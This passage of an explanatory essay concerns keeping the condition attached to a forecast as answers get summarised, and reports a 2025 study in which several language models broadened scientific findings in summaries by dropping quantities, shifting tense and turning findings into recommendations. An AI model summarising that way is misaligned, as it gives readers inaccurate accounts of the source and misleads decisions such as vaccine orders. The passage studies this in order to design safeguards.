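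Regular users may stop reading an explanation that never changes. A person, such as the town's epidemiologist, could notice that the mayor has misunderstood and suggest the follow-up question. But people can't be relied on to keep conditions attached to forecasts either, as the press releases from the IPCC and the University of Edinburgh showed. It is probably safest for the interface to attach the condition to every answer and for a person to explain what follows from that condition. This judgement is based on how human forecasts go wrong, not on a test.

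### What survives a summary

Even a perfect answer may reach most people as a summary, and increasingly an AI system will write it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader than the original:

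- It drops a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment helped" becomes "the treatment helps".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary of a medical article contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the language models as for experts writing in a medical journal's digest. The Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

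ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised in 45% of cases when asked simply to summarise medical abstracts, and in 60% when also told to avoid inaccuracies. Setting the models' temperature (how random their wording is) to zero made broad conclusions much less likely, but most chatbot users can't change that setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test whether summaries keep an "if". Changing "10,000 would fall ill if nobody read this" to "10,000 will fall ill" is similar to the changes they found, since it also removes a limit and alters the verb. But models might keep an "if" more reliably than a past tense. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and today's may do better, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

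A trial registered for 2026, *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, may show how much people's expectations change when a chatbot tells them about monetary policy. The chatbot is to give about 3,000 Americans either a hawkish or a dovish account of the new Federal Reserve chair, and the trial will compare a single exchange with a longer conversation. It isn't designed to show whether participants remember what a forecast depends on.

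Until somebody runs such a test, developers can at least make the condition hard to remove. The interface could display "10,000 if nobody reads this" on one line, instead of a large number with a note underneath, and its copy button could copy the whole line. The answer should also make clear that "nobody" includes software. If the town's AI assistant reads the forecast and orders more vaccine, the condition has failed even if no person saw the number.

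Developers could test their wording quite cheaply by having several language models summarise the full answer in one sentence and counting how many summaries keep the condition. They could then show the summaries to volunteers, explain that the mayor has announced the figure, and ask whether they expect more than 10,000 cases, fewer, or about that many. They should also ask anyone who answers "about 10,000" to say why, because a volunteer who doubts that residents will listen to the mayor could give that answer without misreading the forecast.
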